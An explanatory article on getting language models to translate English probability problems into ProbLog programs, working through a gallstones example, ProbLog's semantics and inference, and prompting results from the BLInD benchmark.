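# Offloading Probabilistic Inference from Language Models to ProbLog by Prompting or Fine-Tuning

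## Probability questions in text and how ProbLog states them

Probabilistic inference means calculating how likely an event is, given some stated probabilities and observations. The probabilities often come in prose, which a computer needs a way to turn into a calculation. For example, we might want to know how likely it is that a patient with flatulence has a very high level of amylase, a digestive enzyme, between 500 and 1400 units per litre.

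Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) work through this question in the appendix of *QUITE*, which presents a dataset of probability problems in English. They give five background sentences, called premises, each of which states the probabilities of one thing under one condition.

| Premise | Condition | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | gallstones 15.31%, no gallstones 84.69% |
| 2 | gallstones | flatulence 39.25%, no flatulence 60.75% |
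| 3 | no gallstones | flatulence 43.07%, no flatulence 56.93% |
| 4 | gallstones | amylase 0–299: 93.46%; 300–499: 4.67%; 500–1400: 1.87% |
| 5 | no gallstones | amylase 0–299: 97.30%; 300–499: 1.69%; 500–1400: 1.01% |

The premises relate flatulence to amylase only because both depend on gallstones. Nobody has checked whether this patient has gallstones, so the answer has to account for both possibilities.

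A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and people use such models to answer questions and write programs. Two common ways to get a model to do a new task are prompting and fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt as the input that a system processes to produce its output. A prompt may contain a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting), and neither kind changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on additional data after its initial training, for instance on texts paired with the programs that correctly translate them.

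A language model can attempt the amylase question by doing the arithmetic itself, or it can translate the premises and the question into a program for a solver, which computes the answer by fixed rules. Researchers call the second approach neuro-symbolic because it combines a neural network with a system that manipulates explicit symbols. To get correct programs, some researchers prompt a general model with examples and others fine-tune a model on solver code, while still others would drop the solver altogether. The solver at the centre of this dispute is ProbLog. Reading a ProbLog program requires a little probability theory and about half a dozen pieces of notation.

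### Random variables and Bayesian networks

A random variable can take one of several mutually exclusive values, each with some probability. Gallstones (G) and flatulence (F) each have two values, yes and no. Amylase (A) has three, one for each range. Variables with more than two values are called categorical, and they are harder to translate because a plain true-or-false statement can't represent all their values.

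A conditional probability is the probability of one event among the cases in which another event holds. Its definition is a ratio:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

Premise 2 gives the probability of flatulence given gallstones, P(F = yes | G = yes) = 0.3925. The reverse conditional, the probability of gallstones given flatulence, is about 0.141 and is not stated in the text.

A Bayesian network organises such numbers using a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a random variable, and an arrow runs from a parent to a child whose probabilities depend on it. Every node has a conditional probability table with one row for each combination of its parents' values. In the gallstones network, arrows run from gallstones to flatulence and to amylase. Gallstones has no parent and therefore a single row, while flatulence and amylase have two rows each. Each of the five premises gives one of these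 five rows in English.

The network fixes the probability of every complete combination of values, called the joint probability, as a product:

P(G, F, A) = P(G) × P(F | G) × P(A | G)

The missing arrow between flatulence and amylase encodes the assumption that, once we know whether the patient has gallstones, learning about flatulence does not change the probabilities for amylase. This assumption also reduces how many probabilities we must specify. The three variables have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of values, so an unrestricted joint table would need eleven independent probabilities. The network needs seven, and the reduction grows quickly with more variables.

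### Three directions of inference

Schrader and colleagues, following a standard textbook by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman, distinguish three ways of reasoning in such a network.

- Causal inference goes from a cause to its effect: it is raining, so the street is probably wet.
- Evidential inference goes from an effect back to its cause: the street is wet, so it has probably rained.
- Explaining-away goes from an effect and one of its causes to another cause: the street is wet, but it has rained, so a street-cleaning machine is now a less likely explanation.

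The directions differ in how much calculation they need. A causal question may require only a lookup, if the observations settle all the parents of the variable in question. An evidential question needs Bayes' theorem, which turns a conditional probability around:

P(cause | effect) = P(effect | cause) × P(cause) / P(effect)

The ProbLog tutorial on Bayesian networks gives an example in which a burglary has probability 0.7, an earthquake has probability 0.2, and either can set off an alarm. If the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to 0.9896 and that of an earthquake only to 0.2275. Computing these figures requires weighing every combination of causes that could have set off the alarm.

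The amylase question belongs to none of the three types. Schrader and colleagues sort questions by whether the observations include a parent of the queried variable, a child of it, or a child together with another of that child's parents. Amylase has no children in this network, and its one parent, gallstones, is unobserved, so the reasoning has to go from flatulence up to gallstones and back down to amylase. Most questions in the dataset fit one of the types, but a network can also answer questions that fit none of them.

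### The notation

Luc De Raedt, Angelika Kimmig and Hannu Toivonen introduced ProbLog in 2007 as an extension of Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The basic unit is the atom, a statement that is either true or false, such as `gallstones` for "the patient has gallstones". An atom can include a detail in brackets, as in `amylase(very_high)`. Each fact or rule ends with a full stop and may run over several lines.

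According to its documentation, ProbLog adds only a few constructions to Prolog. A probabilistic fact is an atom with a probability and two colons in front of it. For example, `0.5::heads.` makes `heads` true with probability 0.5.

A rule has a head and a body, separated by the sign `:-`, which one can read as "if". The head is true whenever everything in the body is true, and a comma in the body means "and". A rule can carry a probability as well:

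```
0.9::alarm :- burglary.
```

If there is a burglary, the alarm goes off with probability 0.9. Putting this probability on the rule is shorthand for adding an independent fact, `0.9::alarm_on_burglary.`, and writing the rule without a number, as `alarm :- burglary, alarm_on_burglary.` A ProbLog program can therefore keep all its probabilities in facts and use rules to derive the consequences.

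The sign `\+` in front of an atom means "not". Its exact meaning depends on the closed-world assumption, which *A Table-Based Representation for Probabilistic Logic* (2021) defines as the assumption that an atom can be true only if at least one rule derives it. (A fact counts as a rule with an empty body.) *Inference in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted CNF's* (2012) illustrates the difference from ordinary logic with a program whose only rule is `a :- b.` Ordinary logic leaves open whether `b` is true, but in a logic program `b` is false because nothing makes it true, and so `a` is false too. For the patient, `\+ gallstones` therefore holds exactly when the fact `gallstones` does not, so the program doesn't need to include the 84.69% in premise 1.

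ProbLog represents categorical variables with annotated disjunctions. *Logic Programs with Annotated Disjunctions* (Vennekens, Verbaeten and Bruynooghe, 2004) introduced this construction. An annotated disjunction lists several atoms separated by semicolons, each with its probability, and at most one of them comes true. If the probabilities add up to less than one, the remainder is the probability that none does. The documentation gives the example of a die, written as six atoms with probability 1/6 each.

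The three amylase ranges belong in one rule because separate rules would make independent choices. A patient with gallstones could then have two amylase levels at once, and in about 6% of cases would have none. Some answers would still be correct, including the one about flatulence, but others would not. Suppose a patient has gallstones and a level outside the normal range of 0–299. The probability that the level is in the highest range is 0.0187 / (0.0467 + 0.0187), or about 29%. Three separate rules would give 1.87%, because ruling out one range would not change the probabilities of the others.

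The last two constructions pose the question. `evidence(...)` records an observation, and `query(...)` names the atom whose probability the user wants.

### The gallstones program

With that notation the whole problem takes seven statements. Schrader and colleagues print such a program, and the version here has simpler names but the same meaning:

```
0.1531::gallstones.

0.3925::flatulence :- gallstones.
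0.4307::flatulence :- \+ gallstones.

0.9346::amylase(normal);
0.0467::amylase(high);
0.0187::amylase(very_high) :- gallstones.

0.9730::amylase(normal);
0.0169::amylase(high);
0.0101::amylase(very_high) :- \+ gallstones.

evidence(flatulence).
query(amylase(very_high)).
```

Each of the first five statements corresponds to one of the five premises, and the last two correspond to the observation and the question. A model that receives only the English sentences, without the graph, still has to work out which variables exist, what values each can take and which depends on which. It must also name things consistently, because ProbLog treats labels with different spellings as different atoms. The English premises and the question write the highest range backwards, from 1400 down to 500, while the program uses the single label `very_high` in all three places.

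Omissions are also a hazard because of the closed-world assumption. Without the third statement, the program would still run, but flatulence could occur only in patients with gallstones. Observing it would then prove gallstones, and the answer would jump to 1.87%.

### Possible worlds

The meaning of a ProbLog program rests on the idea of a possible world, a complete assignment of true or false to every atom. Habib, Belle and He (2026) restate the definition in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*. Each probabilistic fact is an independent choice. The probability of a world is the product of its choices: a factor p for each fact that is true in it and 1 − p for each fact that is false. The probability of a query q is the sum over all the worlds in which q holds:

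P(q) = Σ P(w), over all worlds w in which q is true

Annotated disjunctions fit the same scheme, except that each is a choice among several options instead of two. The independence applies only to the choices. In the gallstones program, flatulence and amylase are dependent because the rules make both depend on the same fact.

Evidence removes worlds. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas*, describe adding the evidence as ruling out every world that is inconsistent with it. The probabilities of the remaining worlds no longer add up to one, so one divides by their total:

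P(q | e) = P(q and e) / P(e)

In ProbLog's *Tossing coins* tutorial, the first coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.6. There are four possible worlds: both heads (0.3), only the first heads (0.2), only the second heads (0.3) and neither (0.2). Evidence that the coins did not both land heads rules out the first world, leaving three with a total probability of 0.7. The first coin is heads in only one of them, so its probability of heads falls from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.2857. The second coin's falls from 0.6 to 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.4286. The coins were independent before the evidence, but now if the first landed heads, the second did not. Explaining away relies on the same mechanism, in which evidence makes independent events dependent.

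### The answer by hand and by ProbLog

The gallstones program makes five choices, one for each of its first five statements. Only three of them matter in any given world, because a choice attached to a rule whose condition fails has no effect, and its options add up to one and drop out of the sum. That leaves the twelve combinations of gallstones, flatulence and amylase. The evidence rules out the six without flatulence. These are the other six:

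| Gallstones | Amylase | Product of choices | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0–299 | 0.1531 × 0.3925 × 0.9346 | 0.056162 |
| yes | 300–499 | 0.1531 × 0.3925 × 0.0467 | 0.002806 |
| yes | 500–1400 | 0.1531 × 0.3925 × 0.0187 | 0.001124 |
| no | 0–299 | 0.8469 × 0.4307 × 0.9730 | 0.354911 |
| no | 300–499 | 0.8469 × 0.4307 × 0.0169 | 0.006164 |
| no | 500–1400 | 0.8469 × 0.4307 × 0.0101 | 0.003684 |

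The query holds in the third and the last of these worlds. Their sum is the joint probability of flatulence and very high amylase:

0.001124 + 0.003684 = 0.004808

Summing over gallstones in this way, when nobody knows whether the patient has them, is called marginalising. The probability of the evidence is the sum of all six rows, 0.42485. (Schrader and colleagues print 0.424856, a slip too small to affect the result.) Dividing gives the answer:

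0.004808 / 0.42485 ≈ 0.0113

The patient has about a 1.13% chance of a very high amylase level. Schrader and colleagues ran their version of the program in ProbLog and got 0.011316399.

With no observations, the probability of very high amylase is 0.1531 × 0.0187 + 0.8469 × 0.0101, or about 1.14%. Observing flatulence lowers this figure very slightly. Flatulence is a little less common among patients with gallstones in this network, so observing it reduces the probability of gallstones from 15.3% to 14.1%, and with it the probability of very high amylase. A reader who trusted medical intuition, or a model that matched the question to familiar associations between symptoms and disease, could easily expect the probability to rise.

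Evidence in this sense is always an observation. Habib and colleagues stress the difference between observing a fact and bringing it about. For example, learning that Alice does not smoke should change our estimate of her cancer risk, but calculating her risk if she is made to stop requires removing the statements that normally determine whether she smokes. Similarly, if a change of diet caused the patient's flatulence regardless of gallstones, the second and third statements of the program would no longer apply, the flatulence would provide no information about gallstones, and the probability of very high amylase would stay at 1.14%.

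## Handing the calculation to an external solver

To answer a probability question with a solver, a language model reads the premises and the question, then writes a program in a formal language. The solver, a separate system, runs the program, and the result becomes the answer. For the amylase question, the model would have to translate the English sentences into the seven ProbLog statements, and ProbLog would then compute the 1.13%.

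*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) puts this pattern into symbols, which with slightly different letters are:

p ~ G(· | x)  and  r = S(p)

Here x is the text, G the model, p the program, S the solver and r the solver's output. The sign ~ means that the model samples its program at random, so the same text can yield a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next. The output r includes error messages as well as results, and a model can use them to correct its program.

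Schrader and colleagues split the writing step in two. Their model translates the premises before the observation and question, because the second translation has to reuse the names from the first.

### From calculator calls to solvers

The idea is older than today's language models. *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) cites work from 2017 and 2021 that relied on classical language parsers or fine-tuned models for probability problems from introductory textbooks. In 2023 several groups applied the idea to large general models. Barua and three co-authors (2026) review these groups' methods in a chapter for the book *Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

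Toolformer, by Timo Schick and colleagues, is a language model fine-tuned to decide when to call an outside tool, such as a calculator or a translation system. A calculator call hands over a single calculation, and the model still has to plan the whole solution. Program-Aided Language Models (PAL), by Luyu Gao and colleagues, and Program of Thoughts, by Wenhu Chen and colleagues, go further by prompting a model to write its reasoning as code, usually in Python, which an interpreter runs to get the answer.

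Two other systems from 2023 replaced the interpreter with a solver. In LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, the model translates sentences into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some things, and a theorem prover determines whether a conclusion follows from them. In SatLM, by Xi Ye and colleagues, the model writes constraints, and a satisfiability solver searches for values that meet all of them. Both systems work with statements that are either true or false, whereas ProbLog also calculates how probable each possibility is. Barua and colleagues conclude that such methods reduce logical errors but depend heavily on the model's ability to translate the meaning correctly into formal language.

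The pattern has since become common. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call symbolic methods "already central" to the development of the most advanced models. Developers use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers to help models answer questions and to supply feedback during training. Many current systems let the model choose among several tools. Their reliability therefore also depends on how the model selects tools and combines the results, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes both steps as often brittle. The ProbLog experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers fix the tool in advance and take its output as the answer.

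### Three amounts of delegation

A model can hand a small or large part of a probability problem to an external solver. Nafar and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on the same questions, prompting GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and other models to write arithmetic in Python, a simulation in Python or a ProbLog program. The questions came from their dataset, BLInD, which describes networks of two to ten yes-or-no events with names such as "green event". The case for prompting covers the accuracy of each method, and the amylase question shows how the work differs between them.

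**Arithmetic only.** In the PAL version, the model derives the formula and leaves the multiplication and division to Python. A correct program would be:

```
joint    = 0.1531*0.3925*0.0187 + 0.8469*0.4307*0.0101
evidence = 0.1531*0.3925 + 0.8469*0.4307
answer   = joint / evidence
```

To write these lines, the model has to derive a formula that sums over patients with and without gallstones and divides by the probability of flatulence. Nafar and colleagues note that most of the problems in the original PAL experiments needed only a few lines of code. But the formula gets longer as the network grows, and it changes with the question. If we wanted the probability of gallstones instead, the model would have to derive a new formula, whereas in ProbLog only the query line would change.

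**A sampling procedure.** The model can instead write a function that generates one imaginary patient at random:

```
def simulate():
    gallstones = random() < 0.1531
    flatulence = random() < (0.3925 if gallstones else 0.4307)
    very_high  = random() < (0.0187 if gallstones else 0.0101)
    return flatulence, very_high
```

Python runs the function many times, discards the patients without flatulence and calculates what fraction of the rest have a very high amylase level. The model no longer has to apply Bayes' theorem, but it does have to order the variables so that every parent comes before its children. Nafar and colleagues consider this the main challenge of the method.

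A simulation gives only an approximate answer. Out of 100,000 simulated patients, about 42,500 would have flatulence, and about 480 of those would have a very high amylase level. The estimated probability of a very high amylase level given flatulence would typically be off by about 0.0005. This is good enough for Nafar and colleagues, who accept any answer within 0.01 of the true probability. Schrader and colleagues allow a relative error of only one part in ten thousand, and a simulation would need about twenty billion patients to typically get that close. Rare observations increase the error, because the program then discards nearly every patient it generates.

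ProbLog does the whole inference, so the language model only declares the probabilities, the observation and the query. The model doesn't need a formula or a sampling order, and it can write the statements in any order. It still has to extract every number from the text and work out which variables depend on which. All three methods require this work, and no solver can do it for the model.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, similarly distinguish declarative programs, which state what counts as a solution, from imperative programs, which state how to find one. ProbLog programs are declarative, while both Python programs above are imperative. Amonkar and colleagues had three recent models translate scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks into programs of both kinds. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the chain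 of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before the program) included work on the solution itself, such as trying out meeting times, although the prompt told the models to leave that to the program. This work made up about a quarter of the reasoning text, and the models did more of it when writing Python than when writing for a solver. Most of it was wasted because the program usually computed the answer again. None of the tasks involved probabilities, but the finding suggests that models may do much of the calculation themselves even when they have a solver.

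### What ProbLog does with a program

ProbLog could answer a query by listing every possible world, as the previous section did by hand, but the list doubles with each additional yes-or-no choice. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas*, which introduced the second version of ProbLog, describes a faster method in four steps.

ProbLog rules can contain placeholders, such as the X in `0.3925::flatulence(X) :- gallstones(X).`, which stands for any patient. Grounding replaces this rule with one copy for each patient in the program. ProbLog works backwards from the query and the evidence and keeps only the statements that could help derive them. For a query about gallstones given flatulence, it would drop both amylase statements.

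**Conversion to a weighted formula.** ProbLog then turns the rules into a Boolean formula, an expression built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Let g stand for gallstones and f for flatulence. The two flatulence rules carry probabilities, so each gets an auxiliary fact of its own: a with probability 0.3925 and b with probability 0.4307. Together the rules become:

f ↔ (g and a) or (not g and b)

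The double arrow means "exactly when". It builds in the closed-world assumption, because f must be false if neither rule makes it true. (Rules that depend on each other in a circle need a more elaborate conversion. If two friends each smoke whenever the other does, the simple formula would let both smoke without anything having started them. Bayesian networks contain no circles, so the problem does not arise here.)

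Every variable also gets two weights, one for being true and one for being false. For a probabilistic fact these are p and 1 − p, so g has weights 0.1531 and 0.8469. Variables that the rules define, such as f, have weight 1 either way, because their probability comes entirely from the facts.

The choice among three amylase levels needs different treatment, and Riguzzi shows in *Reasoning with Probabilistic Logic Programming Languages* how to split it into a series of yes-or-no choices. For a patient with gallstones, the first choice is whether the level is normal (probability 0.9346). The second is whether it is high, given that it is not normal (probability 0.0467 / (1 − 0.9346), or about 0.714). If both answers are no, the level is very high, with probability 0.0654 × 0.286 = 0.0187, as it should be. With this encoding, the gallstones program has seven yes-or-no choices: one for gallstones,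 two for flatulence and four for amylase. They give 2⁷ = 128 possible worlds, and the patient has flatulence in 64 of them.

**Compilation to a circuit.** An assignment of true and false that satisfies a formula is called a model of the formula, in a sense unrelated to language models. The weight of a model is the product of the weights of its variables, and the weighted model count (WMC) is the sum of these weights over all the models. Each model of ProbLog's formula corresponds to one possible world, and its weight is the probability of that world. The probability of a query q given evidence e is therefore a ratio of two counts:

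P(q | e) = WMC(q and e) / WMC(e)

ProbLog rewrites the formula as a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes so that it can compute the counts without going through the models one at a time. In this circuit, the branches of an "and" never share a variable, and the branches of an "or" can never be true together. ProbLog can then replace each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition, because the probabilities of independent events multiply and those of mutually exclusive events add. ProbLog's documentation lists several kinds of circuit, which differ in their further restrictions.

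**Evaluation.** The last step is to put in the weights and calculate. For the gallstones program, after leaving out choices that have no effect, the circuit for the evidence amounts to:

WMC(e) = 0.1531 × 0.3925 × (0.9346 + 0.0467 + 0.0187)
 + 0.8469 × 0.4307 × (0.9730 + 0.0169 + 0.0101)
 = 0.060092 + 0.364760 = 0.424852

Two products replace the sum over 64 worlds. To get the other count, ProbLog uses the same circuit but sets the terms for the normal and high ranges to zero. This gives WMC(q and e) = 0.004808, and the ratio of the two counts is 0.0113, as in the calculation by hand. Once the circuit exists, one pass up and one pass down give the probabilities of all its variables, so a user could ask for all three amylase ranges and for gallstones with hardly any extra computation.

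### The cost of exact inference

Compilation is the computationally demanding step. Evaluating a circuit takes time in proportion to its size, but Marra and colleagues warn that the circuit can be exponentially larger than the program it came from. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem of counting the solutions to an easily checked puzzle. Computer scientists do not expect any method to solve all such problems efficiently. Approximation does not remove the difficulty. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) recounts that Gregory Cooper proved exact inference in Bayesian networks to be NP-hard, and that Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved the same of approximate inference.

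These results concern the worst case, and many large networks are easy. A network's difficulty depends mainly on how densely its variables are connected, which researchers measure by its treewidth. *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) defines the treewidth of a Bayesian network as the treewidth of the graph made by linking any two parents that share a child and then ignoring the direction of the arrows. To find this graph's treewidth, one sorts the variables into overlapping groups and arranges the groups in a tree. Every linked pair must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain any given variable must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the grouping that keeps that group as small as possible.

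The treewidth matters because the standard method builds a table for each group, with an entry for every combination of its variables' values. If 900 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the treewidth is one and no table needs more than four entries. If the same variables form a 30-by-30 grid in which each depends on its neighbours to the left and above, the treewidth is at least 30 and the largest table has more than two billion entries. All known exact algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014). *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) found that even the most favourable family of densely connected graphs allows no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the treewidth.

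When a problem is too large to solve exactly, a solver can approximate the answer. Riguzzi lists sampling as one option. Another is to add up only the few most probable ways of deriving the query, which gives a lower bound on its probability. Marra and colleagues describe some algorithms that maintain both a lower and an upper bound and narrow the gap for as long as the user lets them run.

None of this affects the two main experiments with ProbLog. In BLInD each variable has at most one parent, so the treewidth is always one. The networks of Schrader and colleagues have six variables on average, each with at most three parents. Some are pieces of published networks with hundreds of variables or more, which the researchers cut up to keep them manageable. A solver that handles these pieces instantly might struggle with a full network, but the language model would first have to translate its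 thousands of premises without a mistake.

### What the solver guarantees

ProbLog's answer is right if the program means the same as the text and the text is accurate, assuming that the software has no bugs and the calculation finishes. The answer then follows mathematically, because Fierens and colleagues prove that grounding leaves the probability of the query unchanged and that the weights in the formula match the probabilities of the possible worlds. The solver can't check whether the program matches the text or whether the text describes the patients accurately, because it receives only the program.

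The first condition fails if, for example, a model swaps the amylase figures for patients with and without gallstones. The program still runs, but ProbLog returns 1.75% instead of 1.13%, which is correct for the program as written but wrong for the original problem. ProbLog rejects some faulty programs, such as those with syntax errors, but a program with the wrong meaning can still be valid.

As for the second condition, even a carefully prepared text can be wrong. Schrader and colleagues used a language model to turn their probability tables into English and corrected the results by hand. Two of them then checked 200 of the sentences with numerical probabilities and found that 193 matched the tables without ambiguity. Most of the errors came from rounding very small probabilities to zero. A faithful translation of such a sentence would reproduce the error. A text can also be accurate about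 one group of people and misleading about another. If half the patients at a specialist clinic had gallstones and the other figures stayed the same, the right answer there would be 1.42%.

The guarantee runs in one direction only, so a correct answer does not show that the program was correct. The faulty version of the gallstones program with three separate amylase rules, for instance, still gets the flatulence question right. An extreme case would be a program that contains only the model's own guess:

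```
0.0113::answer.
query(answer).
```

ProbLog would return 0.0113, and the solver would have contributed nothing. Amonkar and colleagues found something similar. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took some or all of their answer from the model's chain of thought, and 47 of these just printed it. When the chain of thought had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched for a solution themselves. To keep models from solving the problem in advance, the researchers replaced the numbers and other values in the text with placeholders and gave the program the actual values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the premature problem-solving without reducing accuracy.

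One advantage of a program is that people can inspect it. A reader who knows ProbLog can compare the gallstones program with the text line by line and find a swapped premise. Marra and colleagues point out that inspection shows how the answer follows from the program, but not why the model wrote the program that way. Inspection can also take a lot of work. The dataset's first author spent several months comparing all 1,192 numerical premises with their ProbLog translations by hand.

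## The view that prompting with examples is enough

People who favour prompting see no need for the laborious task of writing programs for a training set and checking them against the text. A general language model can already read English and write code. A network of yes-or-no events needs only a small part of ProbLog: facts, rules with probabilities, negation, evidence and queries. Three worked examples can cover these, so Nafar and colleagues argue that the model needs no extensive knowledge of ProbLog. A developer writes three programs instead of a training set, and can reuse the prompt when a better model comes out.

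The main evidence for this view is their own study. They posted a first version in February 2024, and the final one appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. The study used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. These models are older than the publication date suggests, and current models are far more capable.

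### The BLInD questions

A computer program generated every question in BLInD, the Bayesian Linguistic Inference Dataset. It first built connected networks of two to ten yes-or-no events, each with at most one parent. For each network, it then filled in random probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 and chose a question whose answer depends on every event. Fixed sentence templates turned the probabilities and the question into English, with colours as names for the events. A Python library for Bayesian networks calculated the correct answer.

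Because each event is limited to one parent, the length of the text depends only on the number of events, which makes that number a fair measure of difficulty. An event's table doubles in length with each additional parent, so without the limit a network of five events could need more text than a network of eight. The text gives separate probabilities for an event being true and being false, which takes 2 + 4(n − 1) sentences for n events, or six sentences for two events and 38 for ten. A ProbLog program can leave out the half that concern events being false.

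Nafar and colleagues tested every model on the same 900 questions, 100 for each size of network. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true value. Raising this tolerance to 0.05 barely changed the scores, because the models' answers were either right or far off.

### What the prompt contains

The prompt for ProbLog starts with an instruction to write a program that represents the probabilities and the query. Three worked examples follow, with two, three and four events, and then the new text and question. The second example is about a pink, a black and a red event. Its sentences follow the pattern "If pink event is False, then black event is True with probability of 45%", and between them they give these figures:

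| Event | Condition | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| pink | none | 87% | 13% |
| black | pink is false | 45% | 55% |
| black | pink is true | 62% | 38% |
| red | pink is false | 42% | 58% |
| red | pink is true | 48% | 52% |

The question is how likely the black event is to be false if the red event is true. The network has the same shape as the gallstones network, with pink in the place of gallstones, and a correct program looks much the same:

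```
0.87::pink.

0.45::black :- \+ pink.
0.62::black :- pink.

0.42::red :- \+ pink.
0.48::red :- pink.

not_black :- \+ black.

evidence(red).
query(not_black).
```

The answer is 0.1887 / 0.4722, or about 40%.

Nafar and colleagues took questions from separate development data, wrote the solutions by hand, and found the three most effective examples by trial and error. Because a model might know little ProbLog, the examples had to cover all the necessary notation: how to record an observation and how to ask about one event or two events together. The choice of examples made a large difference to GPT-3.5. If one colour appeared too often in them, the model would put that event into every solution, even when the new text didn't mention it.

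So prompting does need questions with known answers for testing the examples, but it doesn't need a program for each question. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used the same three example questions for all models and methods, so they did not adapt the examples to the weaker models. A prompt written for GPT-3.5 might have raised its scores.

### Python arithmetic, simulation and ProbLog compared

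The table shows the percentage of correct answers with arithmetic in Python, Monte Carlo simulation in Python, and ProbLog. It gives results for three network sizes and the average over all nine.

| Model | Method | 2 events | 5 events | 10 events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Python arithmetic | 100 | 58 | 7 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | simulation | 100 | 100 | 88 | 94 |
| GPT-4 | ProbLog | 99 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
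| Llama 3 70B | Python arithmetic | 100 | 36 | 8 | 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | simulation | 100 | 96 | 64 | 87 |
| Llama 3 70B | ProbLog | 90 | 87 | 78 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5 | Python arithmetic | 66 | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | simulation | 79 | 65 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 | ProbLog | 87 | 75 | 35 | 62 |

With no tool at all, even GPT-4 averaged at most 29%.

Python arithmetic works for two events and is almost useless for ten, although Python makes no mistakes in multiplication. The difficulty lies in the formula. In the third worked example, black influences pink, and pink influences both yellow and blue. The question is how likely yellow is if blue is false, and the solution takes four steps:

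P(pink) = 0.10 × 0.61 + 0.22 × 0.39 = 0.1468

P(not blue) = 0.40 × 0.1468 + 0.80 × 0.8532 = 0.7413

P(yellow and not blue) = 0.72 × 0.40 × 0.1468 + 0.19 × 0.80 × 0.8532 = 0.1720

P(yellow | not blue) = 0.1720 / 0.7413 = 0.232

The model has to use the fact that black matters only through its effect on pink, which lets it handle black first and then drop it from the calculation. A network of ten events requires a series of such steps in a suitable order. If the question mentions two of the events, a model that misses the shortcuts and lists every combination has to compute 256 products of ten numbers each. The model also can't reuse one formula for every question, since ten events allow 58,025 choices of which events to ask about and which to treat as observed, even before deciding which are true and which false.

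In ProbLog, by contrast, each additional event adds two statements and leaves the others unchanged. Each statement corresponds to one sentence of the text, so a program for ten events is longer than a program for three but not really harder to write. A simulation is somewhere in between, because each event adds only a few lines, but the model has to put them in the right place, usually inside nested "if" conditions.

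ProbLog beats simulation on average, but not for every model and network size. For networks of two to five events, GPT-4 scored 99% with both methods, and Llama 3 did better with simulation (98% against 91%). ProbLog scored higher with all three models only for networks of six to ten events, where it led by 6 points for GPT-4, 9 for Llama 3 and 19 for GPT-3.5. Llama 3 wrote almost flawless Python but sometimes produced invalid ProbLog, which accounts for most of its errors. The choice of solver language is a trade-off because ProbLog leaves less for the model to work out, but models have seen much more Python.

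The result for GPT-4 with ProbLog looks reliable. In the first version of *Probabilistic Reasoning in Generative Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 answered only 20 questions of each size because it was expensive to run. It scored 54% with arithmetic, 86% with simulation and 97% with ProbLog. With five times as many questions, the arithmetic score fell by six points and the simulation score rose by eight, but the ProbLog score changed by only one.

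A score of 96% on networks of ten events also implies that GPT-4 translated individual sentences very reliably. Each program has 19 statements with probabilities, so if mistakes are independent, GPT-4 got about one statement in 470 wrong. At the same rate, it would translate a network of a hundred events without a mistake about 65% of the time. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that even very good prompting would need a way to catch errors in long texts.

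Using the solver adds almost nothing to the running time. The model takes several seconds to write its program, about as long as it takes to write a chain of thought, and the program then runs in a few milliseconds.

### Extracting the numbers or the graph first

Nafar and colleagues also tried breaking the task down. In some versions of the prompt, the model first had to list all the probabilities in the text (number extraction) or all the arrows of the network (graph generation), and then write its program in the same response. On their own, both subtasks are easy. GPT-4 did them perfectly, Llama 3 nearly so, and GPT-3.5 extracted all the numbers correctly at least 94% of the time for every size of network. Yet the effect on the final answers was mixed:

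| Method | Added subtask | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python arithmetic | number extraction | 19 → 29 | 40 → 48 | 48 → 49 |
| Simulation | graph generation | 46 → 49 | 87 → 82 | 94 → 95 |
| ProbLog | number extraction | 62 → 40 | not reported | not reported |

Number extraction helps with arithmetic because the weaker models tended to invent probabilities in the middle of a long derivation. After assigning each number to a named variable, they could use the name instead. Graph generation suits simulation, where the order and nesting of the code have to follow the graph's arrows.

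A ProbLog program already lists the probabilities and dependencies. The statement `0.45::black :- \+ pink.` contains one of each, so a model that extracts them beforehand writes the same information twice. The models' main difficulty with ProbLog was its syntax, which they don't learn by writing numbers as Python variables.

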